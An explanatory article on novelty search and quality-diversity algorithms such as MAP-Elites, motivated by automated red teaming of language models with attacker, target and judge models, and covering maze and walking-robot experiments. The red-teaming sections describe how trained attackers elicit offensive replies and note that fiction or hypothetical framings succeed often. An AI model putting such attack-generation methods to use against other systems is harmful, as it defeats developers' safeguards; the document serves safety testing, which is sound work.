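# Novelty search and quality-diversity algorithms for finding varied AI failures

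## Why search for different failures instead of the worst one?

Novelty search and quality-diversity algorithms return a collection of different candidates, while an ordinary optimizer returns the single best one it can find. Novelty search scores each candidate by how much its behavior differs from that of earlier candidates. Quality-diversity methods sort candidates by kind, usually in a grid, and keep the best of each kind. Both come from evolutionary robotics, a field that designs robots and their control programs by imitating natural selection. By 2024, researchers had applied them to language models to collect many different requests that make a model produce something harmful.

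An evolutionary algorithm starts with a population of random candidates, such as two hundred versions of a walking robot's controller, each with different settings. A program runs each candidate, usually in simulation, and scores its fitness, for instance by how far the robot walked before it fell. The algorithm discards the low scorers (selection) and replaces them with copies of the survivors that have a few settings changed at random (mutation). The cycle repeats until time runs out or the fitness reaches a target. The same procedure can search for a language model's failures if each candidate is a prompt (the text a user types to the model) and fitness measures how bad the reply is.

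### Red teaming by machine

Red teaming means searching for inputs that make a system fail, in order to repair it. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) traces the practice to US military simulations of the 1960s, which were used to anticipate Soviet threats. Early red teaming of language models relied on people typing the attacks. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues released 38,961 attacks from one such effort at the AI company Anthropic in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022).

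The automated version replaces the people with a loop of three models. An attacker writes a prompt, and the target, the model under test, answers it. A judge then reads the answer and marks it safe or unsafe, or gives it a score in between. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) at the AI laboratory DeepMind set out this loop in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. They automated the testing because human testers are expensive, which limits how many tests a developer can run and how varied they are.

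The result is usually reported as an attack success rate, the share of attacks that the judge counts as successful, so 65 unsafe replies to 100 prompts give a rate of 0.65. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that this rate depends not only on the target but also on the choice of prompts, the way repeated tries are counted, and the judge, which is an imperfect stand-in for the developer's definition of harm. The rate also doesn't measure how varied the failures are, so it is the same whether the 65 successes expose 65 weaknesses or one weakness in 65 wordings.

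### How a success score narrows the search

Suppose an attacker has two prompts, one that works 90% of the time and one that works 80% of the time. Using each half the time gives a success rate of 85%, so the attacker scores higher by dropping the weaker prompt, even though it may expose a quite different fault in the target. The same is true with a million prompts, because expected success is a weighted average, which is highest when the attacker uses only the best prompt. If two prompts work equally well, any mix of them has the same average, so the score doesn't reward keeping the second if chance favors the first early in training. This narrowing of a generator's output to a few successful patterns is usually called mode collapse. Selection in an evolutionary algorithm can have the same effect, since the descendants of a slightly better candidate crowd out the rest.

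Designers of trained attackers know about this and usually add a penalty for drifting away from the untrained model. In the form that Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, give, training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the judge's score for the target's reply $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the attacker's distribution over prompts, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same distribution before training, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the one has moved from the other. The best possible attacker under this objective writes each prompt with a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\lambda}$, with $r(x)$ the prompt's average score. Take the two prompts above and assume that the untrained attacker wrote them equally often. With $\lambda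 = 0.1$ the better one becomes about 2.7 times as common as the other. With $\lambda = 0.01$ it becomes about 22,000 times as common. So the penalty slows the collapse without removing its cause, which is also the position of *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026): the pressure comes from the objective itself, and the penalty only pushes back and needs careful tuning.

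The experiment by Perez and colleagues is the standard historical case. Their target was a chatbot running on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Gopher also served as the attacker, and its job was to write opening questions that drew offensive replies. A smaller model, trained on examples of offensive dialogue, was the judge. They compared several ways of getting questions out of the attacker:

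- zero-shot generation, which samples from the untrained attacker after a one-line instruction;
- few-shot generation, which also shows the attacker five earlier questions, chosen to favor those that had worked;
- supervised learning, which trains the attacker on the questions that had worked;
- reinforcement learning, which rewards the attacker for each offensive reply and applies the drift penalty at three strengths.

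They measured variety with Self-BLEU, a score for word overlap within a set of texts (lower means more varied wording), and with the share of three-word sequences that were unique. The last row of the table gives both measures for questions written by paid human adversaries.

| Source of questions | Offensive replies (%) | Self-BLEU | Unique three-word sequences (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7 | 42.3 | 70.5 |
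| Few-shot | 7.7 | 44.3 | 66.8 |
| Supervised learning | 8.7 | 49.8 | 61.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, penalty 0.40 | 13.9 | 51.8 | 60.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, penalty 0.35 | 27.7 | 79.3 | 33.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, penalty 0.30 | 42.3 | 84.4 | 23.3 |
| Human adversaries | 11.7 | 48.5 | 69.1 |

At the weakest penalty, 78% of the attacker's questions contained the word "invisible", because the attacker had found that the chatbot answered badly when asked about being invisible.

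*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024), which applies quality-diversity search to prompts, calls this trade-off steep. That is right for the lower half of the table but too strong for the upper half. Few-shot generation doubled the success rate with almost no loss of variety, and reinforcement learning with the strongest penalty produced questions roughly as hard and as varied as the human ones. The steep drop in variety comes when the penalty is lowered from 0.40 to 0.35, where the success rate doubles and the share of unique sequences falls by nearly half. A designer would have trouble knowing in advance which side of that drop a given setting is on.

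Newer training methods also make attacks less varied. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained an attacker of 14 billion parameters against a small open model that was itself learning to refuse. Tava measured variety as the average distance between the embeddings of attacks with the same harmful aim. An embedding is a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. After 24 updates of the attacker, three separate runs retained 63%, 61% and 63% of the original spread, while the share of aims on which the first attempt succeeded rose from 4% or less to between 58% and 85%. Part of the narrowing occurred because the attacks grew longer, and longer texts lie closer together in this measure. Among attacks of similar length, around 70% of the spread remained. Tava also ended the training early, partly for budget reasons and after looking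 at interim results, which makes the error margins less reliable than they look.

In the follow-up *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) looked for the point in the loop where the narrowing begins. The attacker writes 16 attacks for one aim, and each earns 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. Training then subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If four of the 16 succeed, each successful attack gets about +1.7 and each failed one about −0.6, and the next update makes the wording of the successful attacks more likely and that of the failed ones less likely. These numbers are the same whether or not the four successful attacks resemble one another. In all 72 updates that Tava re-examined from the earlier runs, the successful attacks were more similar to one another than attacks in the whole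 batch were. In the follow-up's main run, a single four-word opening began no more than 16% of attacks between the seventh and eleventh iterations, but 83–88% by the end.

One detail there matters a good deal for anyone hunting failures. Late in that run, attacks with the common opening succeeded 62% of the time and attacks with any other opening succeeded 52% of the time. The attacker had all but stopped writing attacks that still worked more often than not. (Some of them may have been the favorite attack with a different first line, so 52% is no count of separate weaknesses.)

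### Would it do to find the worst failure, fix it and start again?

A natural objection is that repeatedly searching for the worst remaining failure should also produce variety over time, if each repair closes one route to failure and the search moves on to the next.

Tava compared a run in which the target received a training update after every second round of attacks with one in which the target stayed fixed. At iteration 12, halfway through, the attacker facing the updated target had kept 89% of its original spread and the attacker facing the fixed target only 50%, so repair helped for a while. By iteration 24 the figures were 55% and 52%. There was only one run of each kind, and each repair took only about a dozen optimizer steps, so a more thorough repair between rounds might do better. Restarting with new random seeds does not look like much of a remedy either. In all three runs of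 Tava's first study, the most common family of successful attacks, according to automatic labels, was requests presented as fiction or hypotheticals, though its share of the successes ranged from 32% to 79%.

One bad failure is enough for some purposes, such as proving that a safeguard can break. A real adversary also needs only one attack that works, which is why Perez and colleagues count hard test cases as useful for modeling hostile users. But a defender has to deal with every attack that works.

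Developers first use failures for diagnosis. Zero-shot generation had the lowest success rate in the table, but Perez and colleagues ran it half a million times, which gave them 18,444 failures to study. They sorted these into 100 clusters of similar questions. In some clusters, the chatbot went along with dubious premises, which suggested adding training examples in which a speaker rejects the premise. An offensive joke that recurred in the replies appeared 546 times in the training data, where a developer could delete it. Of the 100 phrases most likely to mark a reply as offensive, 37 never appeared in the dataset from human adversaries.

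The varied questions also exposed a failure unrelated to offensiveness. Perez and colleagues checked the replies to the same half million questions for passages copied from the training data and found 1,709. A set of questions mostly about invisibility would presumably have turned up far fewer.

Developers also use the failures to repair the target, by training it on them paired with better answers. What the target learns depends on which failures are in the set. Samvelyan and colleagues argue that a narrow set of attacks is of limited use for both diagnosis and repair, and Tava makes the same point about a defender that keeps meeting similar attacks. The argument is plausible, but Tava's experiments measured the attacks and did not test how well the defender would resist other kinds.

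### What counts as different

Searching for different failures requires a way to decide when two failures are different, and reasonable measures can disagree. In Tava's follow-up, the average distance between embeddings fell by about half in the main run. A second measure, which compared the three-word sequences that attacks had in common, hardly changed in any run. It didn't detect the collapse in variety that the first indicated, because even near-identical attacks shared few exact sequences.

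A search uses a set of features, called its descriptor, to determine whether two candidates differ. Formally, a descriptor is a function $d$ that assigns each candidate $x$ a point $d(x)$ in a behavior space, the space of all possible descriptor values. For every point $z$ in that space, a quality-diversity search looks for the highest-fitness candidate with $d(x) = z$.

Suppose a road authority wants to study serious crashes and sorts its records into nine compartments by speed (low, medium, high) and road type (city street, country road, motorway). A list of the nine worst crashes might consist entirely of high-speed motorway pile-ups, while keeping the worst crash from each compartment gives nine different situations to examine. But if ice caused one medium-speed crash on a country road and a driver falling asleep caused another, both land in the same compartment, and the authority keeps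 only the worse one. Sorting by weather and driver fatigue would have kept both, but might have lost the difference between a city street and a motorway.

The choice of descriptor determines which failures a search can tell apart, which it discards as duplicates, and what its users mean when they call the results varied. For attacks on language models, Wang and colleagues reject word overlap and embedding distance as descriptors, arguing that differences in these measures don't necessarily reflect real differences in what an attack does. They instead use the risk category (the kind of harm a prompt aims at) and the attack style (how it asks), as do Samvelyan and colleagues. Two prompts with the same risk category and attack style therefore count as one kind of failure, even if they work on the target model for unrelated reasons.

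## How does novelty search work, and when does it beat an objective?

Once a search has a descriptor, it can ignore fitness and reward only difference. Lehman and Stanley proposed this method, which they called novelty search, in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (2008). They used variety as a means of solving problems, and claimed that a search that ignores its goal can reach the goal more often than one that pursues it. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) sets out the argument at length and adds a harder test, in which a simulated robot has to walk.

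### Deceptive objectives and stepping stones

An objective is deceptive when improving it leads the search into dead ends. Lehman and Stanley give the example of a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that grips a finger at each end and tightens when the wearer pulls. To get free, the wearer first has to push the fingers together. A search that scored every move by how far apart the fingers were would discard that push. The push is a stepping stone, an intermediate candidate that leads to a more valuable one.

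Walking robots have the same problem. Nearly all the first controllers for a two-legged robot make it fall over, and the one that makes it fall farthest forward scores best on distance. A controller that swings the legs back and forth may be closer to walking, but selection removes it if the robot falls on the spot.

Researchers already had remedies for deception. Some algorithms make similar candidates compete mainly with one another, so that a single family cannot take over the population. Some designers instead lead the search through a series of easier tasks, for example by hanging the walking robot from a string at first. Lehman and Stanley object that the protected families are still selected by the same misleading score, and that a designer must know the stepping stones in advance to choose the tasks. They instead use novelty as a stand-in for stepping stones. After the search has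 found a few ways of falling over, a robot has to stay up for a while to count as new.

They define deception loosely, calling a problem deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm doesn't reach the objective in a reasonable time. This makes it almost true by definition that objectives do badly on deceptive problems, so the case for novelty search depends a good deal on how common such problems are.

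Novelty search explores the space of behaviors, which Lehman and Stanley argue is much smaller than the space of controllers. Countless controllers drive a robot into the same corner of a maze, and if the descriptor is the robot's final position, they all count as one behavior. Walls and physics also limit how many final positions there are. The search therefore doesn't amount to trying every controller, even though novelty doesn't indicate where the solution lies.

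They also argue that the search finds simple behaviors before complex ones. Their experiments used NEAT, an evolutionary algorithm that starts with small neural networks and adds neurons and connections by mutation. Small networks can produce only simple behavior. This part of the argument has held up less well. In *Devising Effective Novelty Search Algorithms* (2015), Gomes, Mariano and Christensen found no significant difference between novelty search with NEAT and novelty search with fixed-size networks, once they had tuned the mutation rate of each.

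### The algorithm

Novelty search changes little in an ordinary evolutionary algorithm except the score:

1. Create a population of random candidates, run each one and record its descriptor.
2. Give each candidate a novelty score by comparing its descriptor with those of the current population and of an archive of past candidates.
3. Copy a candidate into the archive if its score is above a threshold.
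4. Select the candidates with the highest novelty scores and produce new ones from them by mutation and recombination.
5. Stop if a candidate has reached the goal. Otherwise run the new candidates and return to step 2.

The goal appears only in the last step, where it ends the run and has no influence on selection. The novelty score of a candidate $x$ is its average distance to its $k$ nearest neighbors in behavior space:

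$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{dist}\big(d(x), d(\mu_i)\big),$$

where $d$ is the descriptor and $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_k$ are the neighbors, drawn from the population and the archive together.

Suppose the descriptor is a single number, earlier candidates behaved at 1, 2, 3 and 10, and $k = 2$. The nearest neighbors of a new candidate at 2.5 are 2 and 3, each 0.5 away, so it scores 0.5. The nearest neighbors of a candidate at 7 are 10 and 3, at distances of 3 and 4, so it scores 3.5. With a threshold of 2, only the candidate at 7 enters the archive. Later candidates near 7 then score lower. A candidate at 7.5 would have scored 3.5 before, but its nearest neighbors are now 0.5 and 2.5 away, so it scores 1.5.

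In their 2008 experiments, Lehman and Stanley used $k = 15$ and adjusted the threshold during the search. It fell by 5% if no candidate entered the archive in 2,500 evaluations, and rose by 20% if more than four did. Every candidate also had a 0.1% chance of entering regardless of its score. The archive separates novelty search from a random walk, which can return to places it has already visited and treat them the same as new ones.

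### The maze experiment

The main test used a simulated robot in a two-dimensional maze. Six rangefinders measured the distance to the nearest obstacle in six directions, and four radar sensors indicated the direction of the goal. A neural network turned these readings into one output for steering and one for speed. Each robot had 400 time steps, and a run counted as solved when a robot finished within five units of the goal.

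Lehman and Stanley compared three ways of selecting robots. The first used a fitness score of 300 minus the straight-line distance between the robot's final position and the goal. The second, novelty search, used the final position as its descriptor and gave no credit for being near the goal. The third assigned scores at random. All three used NEAT with the same settings, a population of 250 robots, and up to 250,000 evaluations per run. Each ran on two maps, both with dead ends that lead close to the goal. On the hard map, a robot has to pass through places much farther from the goal before reaching it.

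| Selection by | Medium map, runs solved (of 40) | Medium map, average evaluations | Hard map, runs solved (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 | 18,274 | 39 |
| Fitness | 40 | 56,334 | 3 |
| Random score | 21 | – | 4 |

On the hard map, fitness-based search did no better than random selection, so the distance to the goal gave the search no useful guidance. Random selection also did far worse than novelty search on both maps, so removing the fitness objective does not by itself explain novelty search's success. On the medium map, novelty search also found simpler solutions, with about 25 connections per network against 67 for fitness-based search.

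Gravina, Liapis and Yannakakis (2017) replicated the result in *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence*, running both methods 100 times on the same maps with a limit of 75,000 evaluations. Novelty search solved the hard map in 93 runs, while objective-based search failed to solve even the medium map in 29.

Lehman and Stanley drew their mazes to be deceptive, so the margin of 39 runs to 3 doesn't show how large the advantage would be on a maze drawn for some other purpose. Their choice of objective is a weaker criticism. Straight-line distance ignores the walls, and a fitness function that measured distance along the corridors would not lead the search into dead ends. But writing that function requires already knowing the route, which nobody does for ambitious problems.

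### Learning to walk

In the walking task, the deception comes from the physics rather than from a map someone drew. The simulated robot had two legs, each with a hip and a knee, and no torso to help it balance. Its network received only two signals, which indicated whether each foot was touching the ground. Lehman and Stanley gave each robot 15 simulated seconds and ended the trial early if it fell. Fitness was the squared distance from the starting point. The descriptor was a list of the robot's positions at one-second intervals.

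Over 50 runs of each method, the best robots traveled an average of 4.04 meters with novelty search and 2.88 meters with fitness-based search. The single best robot traveled 13.7 meters with novelty search and 6.8 meters with fitness-based search. Novelty search produced a rhythmic gait in 80% of its runs, while more than 40% of the fitness-based runs ended with robots that took fewer than four steps. Distances also varied more with novelty search, with a standard deviation of 2.57 meters compared with 1.04 meters for fitness-based search.

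This comparison is less even than the one in the maze, because the descriptor included the robot's path second by second, while fitness depended only on where the robot ended up. Lehman and Stanley defend this by arguing that including the path in the fitness function would have favored a particular style of walking. The descriptor also suits the task fairly well. Once the nearby positions are used up, novelty search indirectly rewards distance, because a robot that walks farther reaches positions that no earlier robot reached.

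### Which past behaviors should the archive hold?

Lehman and Stanley reported that moderate changes to $k$ made little difference, but gave no figures, and most later work copied their value of 15. Gomes and colleagues tested this claim on six mazes with a population of 200. They tried six values of $k$ from 1 to 199, each with no archive, with an archive that added the six most novel candidates of each generation, and with an archive that added six at random. They ran each combination 180 times. They counted solved runs and also measured how evenly the robots' final positions covered the maze. The second measure is more relevant to collecting varied failures, where there is no single goal to reach.

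For every kind of archive, the old value of $k = 15$ gave the best success rate or one not significantly different from the best. Adding candidates to the archive at random worked better than adding the most novel ones, with more even coverage at every value of $k$ and the highest success rates. One explanation, which Gomes and colleagues take from an earlier paper by Lehman and Stanley, is that each archived behavior lowers the novelty score of everything near it. An archive of the most novel behaviors therefore steers the search away from areas it has just discovered.

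The worst combination was no archive with $k = 199$, which compares each candidate with the whole population. The earlier example suggests that this did badly because averaging over all behaviors rewards a candidate for being far from most of them, even when it nearly repeats an outlier. The candidate at 10.5 is close to the old behavior at 10. With $k = 1$, it scores 0.5 and the candidate at 7 scores 3. With $k = 4$, which takes in all the old behaviors, it scores 6.5 and the candidate at 7 scores 4.5.

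The size of the archive seems to matter less than its makeup. Gomes and colleagues varied the number of entries added per generation and found no significant effect on success. Lehman and Stanley had already limited the archive to 250 entries on the hard map, with each new entry replacing the oldest. All 40 runs succeeded, taking 38,324 evaluations on average, not significantly more than with an unlimited archive.

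Raising the mutation rate doesn't help either. In the study by Gomes and colleagues, coverage became less even as the rate rose. Large random changes to a controller change its network, but don't necessarily make the robot end up anywhere new.

### Novelty search without an archive

The archive can be left out if $k$ is small. Gomes and colleagues found that success rates with no archive and $k = 5$ were not significantly different from the best rates with an archive, though the comparison with the random archive was fairly close to significance ($p = 0.09$). Without an archive, the score depends only on the current population, so there is no record of where the search was in earlier generations.

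*BR-NS* (Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux, 2021) replaces the archive with a different kind of memory, for two reasons. Finding the nearest neighbors takes longer as the archive grows, but if the designer caps its size too low, the search can lose its record of old regions and cycle through them again. Distances also become less informative when the descriptor contains many numbers, because the nearest and farthest neighbors may then be almost equally far away.

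Their method uses two neural networks that take a descriptor as input. The first has random settings that never change, so it assigns an arbitrary but fixed output to every behavior. After each generation, the second network trains to reproduce those outputs for the behaviors that have just occurred. The novelty of a behavior $b$ is the remaining error,

$$\lVert \xi^*(b) - \xi_1(b) \rVert^2,$$

where $\xi^*$ is the fixed network and $\xi_1$ the trained one. The error is small for familiar behaviors, because the second network has practiced on them, and usually large for new ones.

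Over 20 runs in a maze like Lehman and Stanley's, this version eventually covered the whole space, though slightly more slowly than a version with an archive. Salehi and colleagues then tested a four-legged robot in a larger maze, using 16 points along its path (32 numbers) as the descriptor. To check whether the search was forgetting behaviors it had already found, they rescored the populations of earlier generations later in the run. With archives of 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 entries, the novelty of old behaviors first fell and then rose again, a sign of forgetting. This happened less with the trained network. The network also computed novelty scores about four times as fast as the largest archive, but hardly faster than the smallest.

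This is weak evidence for a practical advantage. Salehi and colleagues ran the four-legged task only three times per method because it required so much computation. Every version solved it within the first hundred generations, and the largest archive covered slightly more of the space than the network did. The argument for dropping the archive depends mostly on harder problems with longer descriptors, which they did not test.

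### Rewarding surprise

Gravina and colleagues' surprise search rewards a candidate for differing from what the search was predicted to produce next. The algorithm clusters the candidates' final positions in each generation. It then predicts each cluster's next center by extending the center's movement between the last two generations one more step in a straight line. A candidate's score is its average distance to the nearest one or two predicted centers.

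If the center of a cluster was at 4 two generations ago and at 5 in the last one, surprise search predicts 6 for the next. A candidate at 6 then scores zero, even if no robot has ever been there, while one that returns to 4 scores 2, its distance from the prediction. Novelty search discourages such returns, whereas surprise search allows them whenever the population has been moving the other way.

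Gravina and colleagues compared surprise search with novelty search on Lehman and Stanley's maps and on two harder ones, with 100 runs each. Surprise search solved Lehman and Stanley's hard map in 99 runs, and novelty search solved it in 93. Of the two harder maps, surprise search solved one in 99 runs and the other in 67, compared with 85 and 48 for novelty search. Searching with the ordinary objective never solved either. The predictions in surprise search mattered, since a version that only measured distance from the current clusters solved the hardest map in just 39 runs, and a version with random predictions never solved it.

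Surprise search's lead over novelty search may be partly due to tuning. Gravina and colleagues chose the settings separately for each map, and they tried roughly two dozen combinations for surprise search but only six for novelty search. They also gave novelty search its original archive, which uses a novelty threshold, rather than the random archive that had done better in the study by Gomes and colleagues. Tuning is less of a concern in their second experiment, where they kept the settings fixed across 60 computer-generated mazes. Surprise search succeeded in more runs than novelty search on 40% of these mazes and in fewer on 8%.

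### When ignoring the objective stops paying

The generated mazes also provide some evidence about how common deception is, because nobody designed them to mislead a search. Over 50 runs per maze, novelty search succeeded more often than the objective on 40% of the mazes, less often on 15%, and equally often on 45%. It needed 76,225 evaluations on average, about 10% fewer than the objective's 84,398. On Lehman and Stanley's medium map, it needed 68% fewer. The generator placed walls with gaps at random, and Gravina and colleagues left out mazes that were too easy or too hard, so these results cover only one family of mazes. Still, novelty search seems to be a modest improvement on typical problems of this kind and a very large one on deceptive problems.

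It needs a bounded space of behaviors, however. Lehman and Stanley took two walls away from the hard map, so that robots could leave the maze and drive off into empty space. Novelty search then solved 5 of 100 runs and fitness 2 of 100, which is not a significant difference. Outside the maze, a robot can always end up somewhere new by heading off in a slightly different direction, and it learns nothing about corridors by doing so. Prompts for a language model raise a similar problem, since there is no outer wall around the texts that a user can type. Unless the descriptor supplies one, a search could go on finding new kinds of harmless nonsense indefinitely. (Lehman and Stanley varied the descriptor in the closed maze as well, and most versions still worked.)

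Novelty search also does not reward improving a candidate once it has found one. In a search for failures, it would score a trivial oddity as highly as a dangerous fault if both were equally unusual. Lehman and Stanley suggest using novelty search to find rough solutions and an objective to refine them, or rewarding novelty and performance on the objective at the same time.

Gomes and colleagues compared several ways of rewarding both novelty and fitness, a combination also used in training attacker models. Two of them solved the mazes in significantly more runs than novelty alone. One adds the novelty and fitness scores with equal weight. When novelty got 75% of the weight, the sum was hardly better than novelty alone. The other is NSGA-II, an algorithm that favors candidates for which no rival is at least as good on both scores and better on one. It covered the mazes almost as evenly as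 pure novelty search and reached solutions sooner. Lehman and Stanley describe an earlier replication of the maze experiment in which the roboticist Jean-Baptiste Mouret found that novelty alone was fastest, but combining it with fitness gave more exact solutions. The gain in speed therefore probably depends on the maze.

A third method gave a novelty score of zero to every candidate whose fitness was below the population's median. It did better than pure novelty search on two of the less deceptive mazes and worse on two highly deceptive ones, including a version of the hard map. There the path to the goal goes through positions with low fitness, so robots that reached those positions got no reward.

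## How does MAP-Elites keep both variety and quality?

In their maze experiments, Gomes and colleagues combined novelty and fitness in ways that compare each candidate's fitness with that of the whole population. This suits a search for one solution better than a search for a collection, because some kinds of candidate can never score as high as others. If a search ranks ants and cheetahs together by speed, even a slow cheetah beats the fastest ant, and the ants die out.

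### Competing only with similar candidates

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Evolving a Diversity of Creatures through Novelty Search and Local Competition*, studied this problem with virtual creatures whose bodies and neural-network controllers evolved together in a physics simulator. Fitness was the distance a creature traveled. The descriptor was the creature's height, mass and number of active joints, because the aim was to find many kinds of body.

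Novelty search alone wastes most of its effort on these creatures. In the maze, a robot that kept reaching new positions would eventually reach the goal. But a creature with a new height and mass may not move at all, and novelty search still gives it full credit and breeds more creatures from it.

Lehman and Stanley's remedy, novelty search with local competition, gives each creature a novelty score as before and adds a count of how many of its 15 nearest neighbors in behavior space have lower fitness. Suppose a tall, light creature travels 3 meters and 12 of its neighbors travel less. It scores 12. A medium-sized creature that travels 30 meters scores only 5 if ten of its neighbors do at least as well. Selection then weighs the two scores much as NSGA-II does. (In all versions of the experiment, a further score protected creatures whose genomes had an unusual number of parts.)

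They compared four ways of selecting creatures: by fitness alone, by novelty alone, by novelty and population-wide fitness, and by novelty and local competition. They ran each method 15 times, with 1,000 creatures over 500 generations. Novelty with population-wide fitness produced the creatures that traveled farthest. Novelty with local competition did no better than fitness alone on distance, but its creatures were spread over the body types as widely as those from novelty alone.

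Lehman and Stanley measured how good the creatures were for their type by sorting each final population into bins by body type and comparing the best creature in each bin with the best that any run had found for it. Local competition scored highest on this comparison, on average. A typical run with it ended with worm-like, one-legged and four-legged creatures in the same population. Typical runs with fitness alone, or with novelty and population-wide fitness, converged on one body plan, and typical runs with novelty alone produced many body shapes that could not walk. Variety lowered the top score, because a population of fixed size has fewer creatures for improving the best body plan when it also has to develop the others.

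### One elite per cell

MAP-Elites replaces the neighbors with a fixed grid. The name stands for Multi-dimensional Archive of Phenotypic Elites. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, give the procedure, which is shorter than that of novelty search:

1. Choose a descriptor and divide each of its dimensions into intervals. Every combination of intervals is a cell, and all cells start empty.
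2. Create some random candidates, run them and place each in the cell that matches its descriptor. If several belong in one cell, keep the fittest.
3. Pick one of the stored elites at random, with equal chances for all.
4. Make a copy and mutate it.
5. Run the new candidate and record its fitness and its descriptor.
6. Find its cell. Store the candidate if the cell is empty or if its fitness is higher than that of the elite there, which it then replaces. Otherwise discard it.
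7. Return to step 3 until time runs out.

Suppose an archive has four cells, A to D, with an elite of fitness 0.4 in A, one of fitness 0.9 in B, and nothing in C or D. The search produces a candidate for A with a fitness of 0.6, which replaces the elite there. The next candidate belongs in B and has a fitness of 0.8. The search rejects it because B's elite is fitter, even though it beats the elite in A. A third candidate has a fitness of only 0.2, but the search keeps it because it belongs in C, which is empty. An ordinary evolutionary algorithm with room for four candidates would have kept the four fittest of these five, which all belong in A or B, and discarded the one in C.

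The new candidate can land in a different cell from its parent. The candidate scoring 0.2 in C might be a mutated copy of the elite in B, and it now has the same chance of producing offspring as the one scoring 0.9. One of those offspring might be the first candidate to reach D.

Two numbers usually summarize such an archive. Coverage is the share of cells that are filled, here 3/4. The QD-score, which Pugh, Soros and Stanley (2016), in *Quality Diversity*, introduced, is the sum of the elites' fitness,

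$$\text{QD-score} = \sum_{c\ \text{filled}} f(x_c),$$

where $x_c$ is the elite in cell $c$ and $f$ is fitness. In the example it is 0.6 + 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.7, up from 1.3 before the three new candidates arrived.

Both QD-score and coverage can be misread. A QD-score of 1.7 could also come from two severe failures with a fitness of 0.85 each, or from 17 trivial ones with 0.1 each. If fitness can be negative, filling an empty cell may lower the score. Low coverage may mean that the search did badly, or that nothing can fill the remaining cells, as when no robot of a certain height could have a certain weight. Mouret and Clune therefore divide the number of filled cells by the number that can be filled, which researchers usually have to estimate by counting the cells that at least one run has filled.

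MAP-Elites doesn't need the distance calculations of novelty search, since finding a cell's current elite takes a single lookup. It also can't lose a region in the way Salehi and colleagues observed, because a cell stays filled once a candidate has entered it. In novelty search with local competition, a candidate's nearest neighbors may be quite unlike it early in a run, when there are few to choose from, whereas the range of candidates that compete for a MAP-Elites cell never changes. Because cells stay filled, however, a candidate with one lucky score can hold its cell indefinitely if fitness is noisy.

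### How well did it work in the first tests?

Mouret and Clune tested the algorithm on three problems. They published the results as an early draft and asked readers not to draw firm conclusions from them. Besides coverage and the highest fitness overall, they measured two averages. Reliability compares the elite in each cell with the best that any run of any method found for that cell, and counts an empty cell as zero. Precision makes the same comparison for filled cells only.

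In one test, small neural networks had to decide whether certain patterns appeared on both halves of an eight-pixel retina. Fitness was the share of correct answers over all 256 possible images. The descriptor recorded a network's total wiring, which rises with the length of its connections, and its modularity, the degree to which it divides into separate groups of neurons. The grid divided each of these measures into 512 intervals. Mouret and Clune compared MAP-Elites with an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, novelty search with local competition and random sampling, running each 20 times with the same number of evaluations. For the other three methods, they sorted every candidate ever evaluated into the same grid afterwards, so that these methods weren't penalized for lacking an archive.

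MAP-Elites did significantly better than all three on every measure, including the highest fitness, which was the only one the ordinary algorithm was trying to raise. Mouret and Clune attribute this to deception in the retina problem. However, random sampling filled more cells than novelty search with local competition, which casts some doubt on the comparison with novelty search. They could not explain this result and wanted to check it with other settings.

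Mouret and Clune also traced where the elites came from. Most had a parent in the same part of the grid, though often not in a neighboring cell. Over many generations, their ancestry passed through distant regions, so elites of one kind had served as stepping stones to elites of another. They also cite a study by Nguyen and colleagues, in which MAP-Elites found better candidates for each cell than separate searches that each targeted a single cell.

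The soft-robot test gave a more mixed result. The robots were simulated bodies made of up to 1,000 small cubes of muscle, soft tissue or stiff "bone", and fitness was the distance covered in ten seconds. The descriptor was the share of bone and the share of the space that was filled. The test compared MAP-Elites with an ordinary evolutionary algorithm and a version that also rewarded diversity in the same two features. MAP-Elites had much higher coverage and reliability, but its best robot was not significantly better than theirs, and its precision was significantly worse. The other two algorithms had used all their evaluations on a few cells, while MAP-Elites had spread the same number over a 128-by-128 grid. Only eight MAP-Elites runs and twelve runs of the other two algorithms combined had finished in time for the draft.

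The archive of soft robots also revealed a fault in the simulator that keeping only a single winner would have hidden. In a narrow column of the grid, where robots filled about 7% of the space, they moved surprisingly fast. These robots were vertical sheets one cube thick, and a quirk of the simulator made them fast.

In the remaining test, the algorithm controlled a real arm made of flexible tubes and looked for the greatest height the arm could reach at each of 64 horizontal positions. With 640 trials, it found high positions across the whole range, including a region where a grid search of 729 joint settings found only a few points. The data were too preliminary for statistics. Only the retina test showed MAP-Elites to be significantly better at finding the single best candidate.

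### A robot that recovers from damage

An archive can also be useful when circumstances change after the search ends. *Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014) used MAP-Elites to prepare a six-legged robot for damage that nobody had specified in advance. A gait was a list of 36 numbers controlling the joints, and its fitness was how far a simulated, undamaged robot walked in five seconds. The descriptor was the share of time that each leg spent on the ground. With five possible values for each leg, the grid had $5^6 = 15{,}625$ cells. After 40 million simulated gaits, which took about two weeks on one 16-core computer, an archive held about 13,000 elites, a coverage of roughly 83%.

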